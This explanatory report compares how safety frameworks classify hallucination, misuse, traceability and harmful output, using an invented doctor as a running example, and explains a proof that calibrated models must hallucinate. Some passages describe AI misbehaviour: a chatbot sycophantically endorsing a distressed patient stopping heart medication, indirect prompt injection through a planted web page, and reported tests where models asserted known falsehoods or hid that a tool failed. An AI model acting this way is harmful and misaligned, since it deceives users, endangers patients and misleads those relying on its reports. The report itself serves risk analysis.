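# Hallucination, Misuse and Lack of Traceability in Generative AI: How the Risks Differ and How Each Is Mitigated

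## How generative models produce output, and four ways the result can go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video by imitating patterns in the material it was trained on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, reports that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. The output of these systems can go wrong in four ways. A chatbot may state a falsehood that nobody asked for (hallucination). A person may use the system to defraud or defame someone (misuse). Readers may be unable to establish where a text came from (lack of traceability). The output may also injure the person who receives it although nobody intended harm, which this report calls harmful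 output. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another, for reasons that start with how a model produces a sentence.

### Predicting the next word

The model behind a text chatbot is a large language model: a neural network, meaning a mathematical function whose results depend on a vast set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and feeds the longer text back in, and so on until a token comes up that marks the end of the answer. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, writes the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

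P(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far, about an invented doctor, reads "Dr Joan Tilbrook is a cardiologist. In 2019 she". "Joined" and "became" are likely next words, while "pleaded" is much less likely but still possible. If the software picks "pleaded", "guilty" becomes a very likely next word, and the text will probably go on to mention a court and a sentence, because every later token depends on the ones already there.

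The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers gather text from books, articles, websites and forums, clean it and cut it into tokens. The model then predicts each token from those before it, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months for a leading model, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns many facts along the way, because facts help to predict text. But it is trained only to match the collected text, and no step checks whether a sentence is true. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes confident falsehoods as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed".

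To train most image generators, developers add random noise to real pictures step by step, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over many steps, with the user's text prompt steering each prediction. As with text, no step checks the result against reality. But hallucination is mostly a problem of text because, as NIST notes, users often want invented images, audio and video.

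### Training on human preferences

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of post-training data sets, pretraining gives the model command of language and knowledge of the world, and post-training adapts it to follow instructions, specialise and behave helpfully.

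The classic method has three steps, which Gu sets out in detail. People first write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to reproduce them (supervised fine-tuning). Next, the model generates several answers to each prompt and people rank them. From the rankings the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give a higher score to whichever of two answers people preferred. Finally, the language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

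r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_SFT is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model, and β sets its weight. It is there because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well only because of its errors.

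Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the best-known early test of preference training, in which Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the model had to stick to a supplied text, preference training roughly halved how often it added unsupported information, from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. Toxic language decreased only when the prompt asked for respectful output, and two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. The judgements came from about 40 people, most of them English speakers.

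These models are old, so we can infer little from the figures about the error rates of current ones. A more lasting limitation of the method is that raters can reward only what they can see. Someone who has never heard of Dr Tilbrook may well prefer a fluent, specific paragraph about her to an admission of ignorance, and has no quick way to find out that the details are false. Türkoğlu concludes that engineers should test factual accuracy separately from whether people like the answers.

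Developers have since added other training methods. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists the usual ones as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked, so the reward does not depend on a rater's preferences. A paragraph about a living person seldom has a reference answer to check it against, so developers still use human judgement. The AI developer Anthropic, in its published safety assessment of the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes hiring crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the models with hostile prompts.

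### The product around the model, and the people around the product

Members of the public use a model through a product that contains it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. A product may also include filters that block certain requests or answers.

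The difference matters for safety because the same model can behave differently in two products. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Safeguards can also change which model answers. In a version released that June, questions on certain topics went to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had set these safeguards cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Asking whether "the model" is safe is therefore incomplete, because some protections are in the software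 around the model, and a person who obtains only the parameters doesn't get those.

At least five parties can contribute to an incident or be harmed by it. The *developer* trains the model. The *deployer* builds it into a product for others to use, and may be the same company or, for example, a clinic or shop that rents access to someone else's model for its customer service. The *user* types the request. A *platform*, such as a social network or review site, spreads the output to more readers. A *third party* is a person or organisation harmed by a system they didn't choose to use. These roles can overlap. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, is both deployer and user, with no company in between to filter or log anything. The developer also depends on suppliers of data sets, software libraries and earlier models, and NIST warns that there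 may be too much training data for humans to vet.

### Risk, harm, failure mode and mitigation

NIST defines *risk* as a composite of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, though it prescribes no formula for combining them. A chatbot that answers a million questions a month about named people would make 20,000 errors if it got a middle name wrong in one answer in 50, but almost nobody would be worse off. If it also invented a criminal record in one answer in 100,000, there would be only ten such errors, any of which could end a career. In practice, both likelihood and severity are hard to estimate. Developers disclose little about their training data, and NIST calls the science of measuring AI safety generally immature.

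The definition of risk comes from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations of all kinds. NIST is now revising the framework, and in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, among other subjects. The definition of risk is not on the list of changes.

A *harm* is a loss or injury to someone. NIST points out in a footnote that any claim of harm assumes a baseline that the AI system has made worse. The baseline is obvious when a doctor with a clean record now appears to be a convict. When a patient took bad advice from a chatbot, it depends on whether the patient would otherwise have called a nurse, searched the web, or told nobody.

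A *failure mode* is a way that a system, its makers, its users or its surroundings cause harm. The definition is broad because one incident can have several failure modes, and some may lie outside the model. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and recorded, for each, who was harmed, what the harm was, and every technical or social failure that contributed.

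A *mitigation* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Examples include better training and a phone line for defamed people to reach someone who can correct the record.

### One doctor, four failures

Dr Tilbrook works at a county hospital and has never faced a criminal charge. A paragraph appears stating that she pleaded guilty in 2019 to selling prescriptions. Three questions help clarify what happened: what failed, whether anyone intended harm, and who could have prevented it.

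Suppose first that a patient asks a chatbot who Dr Tilbrook is. The answer gives her speciality and hospital correctly, then adds the guilty plea, perhaps with a case number. This is hallucination. The failure is in the model's prediction, which produced a sentence of a common type but with no factual basis. Nobody intended harm. The developer could have trained the model to abstain (decline to answer) when it lacks the knowledge. The deployer could have had the product fetch documents and answer from those. The patient could have looked up the case number, but an invented citation is the sort of detail that persuades people not to check, which is why NIST lists it as an aggravating factor. Dr Tilbrook could not have prevented the error, since she had no part in the conversation, and she may never learn of it.

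A former business partner with a grudge could also tell the chatbot to write a local news report about her guilty plea. The output may match the hallucinated paragraph exactly, but here the model has done what the user asked, and the intent is clearly the user's. If anything failed, it was the safeguards that should have led to a refusal. NIST distinguishes misinformation, which can arise by accident, from disinformation, which requires an actor who means to deceive or do harm. Improving the model's factual accuracy doesn't help here, and might even produce a better smear by getting the hospital and courthouse right. The developer and the deployer can make the chatbot refuse, but the partner can rephrase the request as a scene from a novel or use an open-weight model at home. After that, prevention depends on the platform that publishes the report and on defamation law.

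Both of those cases assume that somebody knows how the paragraph arose. Dr Tilbrook will more likely see it as a screenshot in a neighbourhood group, copied four or five times, with no author or date. She cannot tell whether a chatbot invented it, an enemy had a chatbot write it, or a person wrote it without AI. Traceability has failed, because either no record of origin ever existed or the record was lost in copying. Since nobody can establish intent, she does not know whether to ask a developer for a correction or a court for an injunction, and the developer cannot fix a fault that nobody can attribute to its model. The deployer could have kept logs or attached a signed statement of origin to the text, the developer could have built in a hidden statistical mark, and the platform could have preserved any information attached to the first post. None of these measures would have made the paragraph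 true, and even an accurate paragraph can be untraceable. Traceability also covers the data and components that shaped the text. If the accusation came from a garbled web page in the training set, someone would have to find that page.

The last case is harmful output. Dr Tilbrook's hospital puts a chatbot on its website that answers patients in her name. A frightened man writes that his heart tablets make him feel dreadful and that he sees little point in continuing them. He receives a warm reply, signed Dr Tilbrook, that agrees with him and assures him that the choice is his and that many people feel better after stopping. Each sentence may be factually defensible, so the reply could pass a check for hallucination. The man is not an attacker, so a safeguard that looks for malicious requests would not detect a problem. The failure lies partly in the model, which generated a reply agreeing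 with a man in distress, and partly in the product, which presented that reply as a cardiologist's and had no way to pass him to a person.

Nobody at the hospital meant to harm him, but the hospital, as deployer, was best placed to prevent the harm. It could have kept Dr Tilbrook's name off the replies and sent such messages to staff. The developer could have trained the model to recognise the danger and respond to it. NIST cites studies in which people in distress reacted badly to unhelpful chatbot replies, so refusing to talk might not have been enough. The man was the person least able to judge the advice. Dr Tilbrook is again a third party, this time to replies that carry her signature.

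## How published typologies separate the categories

Dr Tilbrook's four cases differ in what failed and in whether anyone meant harm. A typology divides AI risks into named kinds, and whoever writes one has to choose which of these differences to sort by. Published typologies have grouped risks by the harm done, by its cause, and by what a model's output should look like. Someone who takes an incident count from one typology and a safety plan from another may therefore be comparing different things under the same name.

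### Sorting by harm

Many later lists build on the work of Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom were then at DeepMind. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021) describes 21 risks in six areas. A 2022 revision, *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models*, keeps six areas under slightly different names: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The revision also separates observed risks from anticipated ones.

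"Malicious uses" is the only one of the six areas defined by motive, while the other five are defined by an injury or the setting where it happens. If the areas were sorted strictly by harm, the guilty plea that a chatbot invented for Dr Tilbrook and the one her former partner requested would belong together, because they damage her in the same way. Weidinger and colleagues separate them. This helps anyone choosing a remedy, but it makes the boundary between two of the areas depend on the user's intentions, which someone reading the generated paragraph cannot see.

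Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to fit the competing lists into one scheme. *The AI Risk Repository* collects 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications in a public database. The group needed two schemes because some classifications listed broad causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", while others listed specific hazards, such as "noisy training data", and the two kinds of entry did not map onto each other.

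One of the two schemes, the domain taxonomy, sorts by hazard or harm. Six of its seven domains closely match the areas of Weidinger and colleagues. The seventh covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems and is the largest, with 26% of entries. Malicious actors and misuse make up 16% of entries and misinformation only 4%, though 46% of the source documents mention misinformation. These shares reflect how finely authors have divided each subject, so they don't show how often each harm occurs.

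### Sorting by cause

*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), divides risks by origin. Of the 28 risks in the January 2025 edition, nine arise in proper use (when the user has no harmful intent), seven come from misuse, and twelve come from attacks.

The guide clearly distinguishes misuse from attack. In misuse, the model works as designed and a person puts the result to bad use, as when a fraudster has it write an email that tricks people out of their passwords. In an attack, someone interferes with the model or extracts confidential data from it. Dr Tilbrook's former partner commits misuse when he asks for a fake news report. If he instead planted a web page with hidden instructions that made her hospital's chatbot repeat the accusation, that would be a type of attack called indirect prompt injection.

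Other authors would classify the planted page differently. Gu discusses prompt injection under harmful instructions, and NIST puts it under information security. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) split it between their sections on cyberattacks and on malfunctions. None of these placements is wrong, but anyone counting "misuse" across the four documents would include the page in some and miss it in others.

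The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* groups risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes hallucination as a malfunction, one of five reliability problems alongside basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and breakdowns among several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Systemic risks are those that result from widespread use across society and the economy, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

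The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) also has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Omitting them was an editorial decision and does not imply that the experts now consider these problems minor.

The second MIT scheme, the causal taxonomy, ignores subject matter and classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional (an expected result of pursuing a goal) or unintentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. The invented guilty plea would get the codes "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", and the one that the former partner ordered would get "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment". But the warm reply that encouraged a frightened man to stop his heart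 tablets gets the same codes as the invented guilty plea, although fact-checking might catch one and not the other. Only the domain taxonomy can separate them.

The causal codes also show that published risk descriptions often leave intent unclear. Someone deciding whether to make a model better informed or make it refuse would need to know the intent first. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation. They coded 34% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and for the remaining 31% the source did not clearly specify intent. In 20% of entries, the cause was ambiguous or was neither a human nor an AI system.

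*4 Types of Gen AI Risk and How to Mitigate Them*, by Öykü Işık, Amit Joshi and Lazaros Goutas (*Harvard Business Review*, 2024), gives managers a simpler grid. It sorts risks by intent and by whether people create content with AI or consume what someone else has created. Deliberately creating harmful content is misuse, while creating faulty content by accident is misapplication, which includes hallucination. Knowingly spreading dubious content is misrepresentation, and spreading it in good faith is misadventure. Most typologies overlook people in this last group, such as the neighbour who reposts the screenshot about Dr Tilbrook. The grid fits the frightened patient less well. He consumed the reply in good faith, but his problem was bad advice, and knowing that a machine wrote it would not have made him safer.

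### Lists that mix their principles

NIST lists twelve risks and labels each by its outcome, its object or its source, so the list has no single sorting principle. The twelve are:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation (hallucination)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization, which includes outputs that are too uniform
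- human-AI configuration, which covers over-reliance and emotional attachment
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

One incident can easily match several entries. The invented guilty plea is confabulation, but it also falls under information integrity, which covers accidental as well as deliberate falsehoods. This overlap is harmless when an organisation is checking for risks it has missed, but it makes incidents harder to count.

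In a footnote, NIST offers "one possible way" to regroup the twelve risks into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks. It puts confabulation, dangerous recommendations, harmful bias and the value chain in the model group, environmental impacts and intellectual property in the ecosystem group, and data privacy in all three. The misuse group is the hardest to defend. It includes weapons information, information security and abusive content, as expected, but also human-AI configuration, even though a lonely person can become attached to a chatbot without misusing it. It also includes information integrity, even though the definition of that risk covers accidental falsehoods.

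According to the footnote, part of this grouping comes from the interim version of the report that Bengio chairs. The two official bodies therefore agree on a three-way split largely because one borrowed from the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that the split is the natural one.

Gu lists five requirements for what a responsible model should and should not generate: truthful content, no toxic content, no compliance with harmful instructions, no leaking of training data, and content that others can identify as machine-made. Gu calls the list incomplete and says it reflects what researchers and industry care about most. The list usefully separates toxic content, which an ordinary user may receive unasked, from answers that a hostile user extracts, a distinction close to the one between harmful output and misuse. The requirements are also fairly easy to turn into tests. But they apply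 to what the model generates, and some of the failures at Dr Tilbrook's hospital were in the product around it.

### Where the four problems fall

The table below shows where each typology would put the four problems. The codes for the MIT causal taxonomy come from applying its definitions to Dr Tilbrook's cases, and individual entries in the database may have different codes.

| Typology | Sorts by | Hallucination | Misuse | Harmful output | Traceability |
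|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Area of harm | Misinformation harms | Malicious uses | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; human-computer interaction harms | No area |
| Alt and colleagues | Origin | Proper use: lack of output quality | Misuse (seven risks) | Proper use: problematic and biased outputs; automation bias | Proper use: lack of reproducibility and explainability. Detection is a countermeasure |
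| NIST | Outcome, object or source | Confabulation | Several, including weapons information, information integrity and abusive content | Dangerous content; harmful bias; human-AI configuration | Value chain, for components. Content provenance is among the suggested actions |
| Gu | Requirements for output | Truthful content | Refusing harmful instructions | No toxic content | Identifiable content |
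| Slattery and colleagues, causal | Entity, intent and timing | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | No fixed code |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Hazard or harm | Misinformation | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity; human-computer interaction | Lack of transparency or interpretability |
| Işık, Joshi and Goutas | Intent, and creating or consuming | Misapplication | Misuse; misrepresentation | No clear cell | No cell |
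| Bengio and colleagues | Broad cause | Malfunctions: reliability | Malicious use | Malfunctions (misleading advice); systemic risks (human autonomy) | No category. Detection is part of societal resilience |

Every row has a recognisable category for hallucination, and nearly every row has one for misuse. Harmful output is much harder to place. Slattery and colleagues include advice under toxic content, so the reply to the frightened man could count as that. It could equally count as unsafe reliance on a machine in a medical emergency, which they put in a different domain. Alt and colleagues list no risk that quite describes the reply. They attribute problematic outputs to bad material in the training data, such as hate speech, which may not have been the cause of a polite and sympathetic reply.

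Some of these schemes have changed since publication. The first version of the MIT repository, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. By March 2025 the team had added 22 documents and a 24th subdomain, for risks from interactions among several AI systems, but the seven domains and three causal codes did not change.

The BSI also kept its three origins when it extended its guide to image and video generators in January 2025, but it renumbered and merged many of the risks under them. Hallucination was previously part of a risk's name and is now an example under "lack of output quality", together with out-of-date information. Citations by risk number need to give the edition, because R7 was automation bias (excessive trust in a machine's output) in the 2024 edition and is now lack of reproducibility and explainability.

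NIST's twelve risks date from July 2024 and appear in a companion document to its general framework. The agency is revising that framework under orders to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST makes the same changes to the companion document, it will have to reword at least the definition of information integrity, which mentions misinformation campaigns. The definition of confabulation does not use the word and could stay as it is. The list would then still cover factual errors by a model but cover less of the spread of falsehoods through society, and the reason for that distinction would be more political than technical.

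### Is lack of traceability a risk or a condition?

The last column of the table is the most uneven, partly because authors use related words for different things. When Alt and colleagues write that poor explainability complicates traceability, they mean that nobody can work out why a model produced a particular output. Dr Tilbrook, looking at a screenshot with no author or date, wants to know who or what produced it. A perfect explanation of the model's inner workings would help her only if she already knew that a model was involved, and which one.

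NIST lists untraceable components among its twelve risks, but treats content provenance, the record of where a finished text or image came from, as a defence against other risks. The component risk is the "non-transparent or untraceable integration" of components that a developer gets from others. A product may contain so many that nobody can attribute a fault to any one of them. Provenance appears in the suggested actions because it is one of four subjects on which the working group behind the document concentrated, along with governance, testing before release and incident disclosure. NIST suggests that organisations document the origin and history of their training data and generated content, and tags this action with data privacy, information integrity and intellectual property. It also suggests that they keep records of changes that third parties make to content, and tags that action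 with information integrity, intellectual property and the value chain.

Gu goes further and makes identifiability a requirement in itself, mainly for copyright reasons. People should be able to detect that a machine made something, for example from a watermark, and to identify which model made it. For images, Gu also discusses tracing an output back to the training data behind it. On this view, an unmarked picture fails the standard even if it is accurate and harms no one, so failing the requirement is not the same as posing a risk.

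At the other extreme, Bengio and colleagues have no category for traceability. They list tools for detecting AI-generated content among the ways to build societal resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm that other safeguards failed to prevent. Elsewhere, they mention that difficulty in tracing makes other problems harder to manage. For example, misuse of open-weight models is difficult to trace, and when several agents work together, it may be hard to establish when and how a failure happened, and so who should be liable.

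There is a good argument for stopping there and calling lack of traceability a condition. A missing record does little harm by itself. The accusation hurts Dr Tilbrook, and the missing record makes the injury last longer because she can't get the accusation corrected. A firm that scored the two as separate harms would count some of the damage twice. Definitions in the typologies support this view. The nearest entry in the MIT repository, lack of transparency or interpretability, lists its effects as mistrust, trouble in holding people accountable for harms, and an inability to find and correct errors. The last two arise only when something else has gone wrong. Alt and colleagues write that poor explainability could amplify existing risks, giving the example of a user who can't tell that hidden instructions have influenced an answer.

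The argument for a separate category is that some harms can occur without false content or misuse. One is model collapse, which can happen as AI-generated text spreads across the web and developers use it to train new models. A model trained on too much of this text may lose the rarer patterns in human writing and become repetitive or incoherent, even if the text is accurate and inoffensive. Another is a general loss of trust. Alt and colleagues warn that people who believe they are surrounded by AI-generated content may come to doubt genuine information and mistake it for a fake. Suppose that the hospital posts an authentic statement clearing Dr Tilbrook, and the neighbourhood group dismisses it as the work of a chatbot. She is worse off even though the statement is true and nobody has misused AI.

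One way to weigh the two arguments is to ask how much of the harm would remain if a perfect record of origin existed. Much of the harm from the screenshot would remain. Dr Tilbrook would know whom to contact and some neighbours would stop believing the story, but a false accusation would still be going round. Model collapse would mostly disappear, because developers could limit the share of generated text in their training data. The hospital's statement is similar, since a record that the neighbours trusted would remove their only objection.

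Lack of traceability seems to be a condition in most incidents that begin with false or malicious text, and a risk in its own right when people need to know where content came from. A tally of harms should probably not count it separately for every untraceable falsehood, but a list of mitigations should address it separately, because neither a more accurate model nor a stricter refusal policy will produce the missing record of origin.

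The BSI's guide shows the effect of not drawing such a line. Its grid matches 28 risks to 20 countermeasures, and it lists five countermeasures for lack of reproducibility and explainability, including explainability methods and retrieval. The five do not include detecting AI-generated content, recording which data went into which version of a model, or logging what an application did. All three measures are in the guide, but Alt and colleagues matched them to other risks.

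### Why lists of measures follow a different order

The risks do not each have their own set of remedies. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. NIST's document on generative AI supplied 203 of them, more than any other. The researchers had hoped to use language models for help with the extraction, but people did it because the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures.

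The team overlaps heavily with the one behind the MIT risk repository and had that group's risk taxonomy to hand. Grouping the measures by the risk they address was one of five structures it tried. Another arrangement held more of them, one that combined the stages of a system's life with the distinction between technical and social measures. After three rounds of revision the result was four kinds of organisational activity:

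| Kind of activity | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management, board structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Securing model parameters, constraining behaviour, filtering and labelling content |
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Documentation, incident reporting, recourse for users |

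Another 16 measures, such as "avoiding hype", did not fit any category. Few of the 831 measures are technical. None of the 23 subcategories is specific to hallucination, and measures for traceability are scattered. Labelling of AI-generated content shares a technical subcategory with filters against misuse, records of training data come under data governance, and incident reports come under transparency.

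The BSI's grid helps explain why sorting measures by risk works badly. Alt and colleagues tick comprehensive testing against 25 of their 28 risks and training on human feedback against 17, so a list arranged by risk would have to repeat both measures under most of its headings. They tick more specialised measures far less often, with retrieval ticked against four risks and detection of AI-generated content against three.

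Matching measures to risks is therefore a separate task, which Saeri and colleagues call a critical next step. Seven of the 13 frameworks, accounting for 539 of the 831 measures, make the match explicitly. Two imply it in their wording, and four do not attempt it. Each explicit match uses its own framework's risk categories. NIST, for example, tags its actions with its own twelve risks, so a company that has organised its safety work around the BSI's 28 would have to translate every tag and would face the same boundary problems as in the planted web page example.

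The BSI's grid matches risks to countermeasures. It lists 13 measures for lack of output quality, which includes hallucination, and 11 for the deliberate generation of fake content. Seven measures apply to both, including testing, better training data and the filtering of inputs and outputs. Retrieval, explainability and checking of outputs by users are listed only for poor quality, while detecting AI-generated content and limiting access to the model are listed only for fakes. An organisation worried about both problems could start with the seven shared measures, but it would still need separate measures for each.

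Alt and colleagues acknowledge that their grid is not exhaustive and that some assignments are debatable. They write that monitoring an application can reveal unwanted behaviour during misuse, yet they tick logging and monitoring for none of their seven misuse risks. They also report that giving an image generator a database of reference pictures can reduce bias, but they do not tick retrieval for biased outputs. The ticks also do not show how much a measure helps, and Saeri and colleagues did not assess effectiveness or cost either.

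## Why models state falsehoods, and how often

Alt and colleagues group all factual errors under "lack of output quality". But a model can produce a false sentence about Dr Tilbrook in at least four ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

### Contradiction, invention, copying and lying

Suppose a patient pastes the hospital's biography of Dr Tilbrook into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The biography gives 2004 as the year she qualified, but the summary gives 2014. The summary contradicts its source, and anyone who has the biography can catch the mistake. With the invented guilty plea, the patient supplied no document, and the claim is factually false. A summary can also match its source and still be false, if the biography itself has the wrong year.

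Google tests for the two problems separately. VentureBeat reports that its researchers distinguish "contextual factuality" (sticking to the data provided) from "world knowledge factuality" (getting facts right from memory or the web). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes their benchmark, a standard set of test questions that covers four abilities: answering from a supplied text, handling questions that involve images, recalling facts from the model's parameters, and searching. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 68.8%. It scored 69.0% on supplied texts but only 46.1% on questions involving images.

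A model can also copy an error from its training data. For example, a web page might wrongly name Dr Tilbrook as the defendant in a trial where she was an expert witness. A model that repeats this has learned its training text correctly, but the patient still sees the same false sentence as before. Correcting or removing the page before training would prevent this error, but not one the model invented.

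Lying is different because the model has the right information but asserts something else, so teaching it more facts would not help. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts (a deployer's standing instructions) that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, likewise covers hallucination and deception in separate chapters. In one deception test, the model gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The testers count how often its final message fails to admit this. At the highest reasoning effort (the setting for how much a model computes before answering), the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this admission ten times as often as Astra. The test cannot show how many of the misleading messages were lies, because a missing admission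 could be an oversight.

### From writing a sentence to judging one

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation of why language models invent facts. As an opening example, they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot replied that it did not know.

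The explanation starts with a simpler task than writing, which is labelling texts as valid or not. Every plausible text that a model might produce belongs to either a valid set V or an error set E, and an honest "I don't know" counts as valid. Half the texts to be labelled are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are random members of E.

Any language model can do this labelling, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

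err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of exam items it mislabels ("iiv" means "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. When |V|/|E| and δ are both small, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it mislabels exam items.

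The factor of two arises because errors and valid texts each make up half of the exam. If the model gives a false text a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, the rule wrongly labels it valid. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there.

The other mistake is to rate a valid text too low. Suppose such texts have a total probability of 10% in the training distribution, and therefore make up 5% of the exam. A calibrated model also gives about 10% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid texts, since there are few of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must go to errors. The error rate is again about twice the share of the exam that these misjudged texts make up.

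To apply the formula to one birthday, suppose Dr Tilbrook's is missing from the training data and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the right one. It mislabels the valid half of the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the error rate of a random guess, which is wrong for 364 of the 365 dates.

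### What the proof assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, so their result shows that a model would invent facts even if its data were perfectly clean. Real data contain many errors, and they expect these to raise the model's error rate.

The assumption about calibration matters more. Calibration here means that the model and the training distribution give about the same total probability to the texts above the threshold. A weather forecaster is calibrated in a similar sense if the average forecast chance of rain over a year matches the share of days on which it rained. Pretraining tends to produce this match because, if the model gave these texts too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions.

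A model that isn't calibrated can avoid stating falsehoods. For example, a program that replies "I don't know" to everything never states one, but it imitates human writing very poorly, so its δ is large and the formula no longer implies that it must make errors.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues apply the same approach to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's answer gives no clue to anyone else's. A calibrated model's hallucination rate on these facts is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once.

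Counting facts that appear only once is based on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is about 20%.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in a training set appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same sort will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. The model has learned to write like obituary writers, who state dates they know, so it states a date too, without any basis for choosing one. On these questions it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which gives an overall error rate of 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

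The full theorem subtracts small corrections for miscalibration, the number of possible wrong answers and the size of the training set, so the result is "at least about 20%". Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could have an error rate almost as low as this limit. Adding expressions of ignorance to the training text does not remove the problem, because a calibrated model reproduces how often people admit ignorance, and people lack different knowledge than the model does.

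Country capitals all appear many times in the training data. The fraction that appears only once is zero, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. It does not guarantee correct answers either, but in practice models rarely get capitals wrong.

Models also make errors unrelated to rare facts. For example, they have trouble counting the letters in a word because they process tokens, which often contain several letters. Kalai and colleagues also give an older example, the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence starting with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" and cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It must get at least half of these completions wrong, however much text it was trained on.

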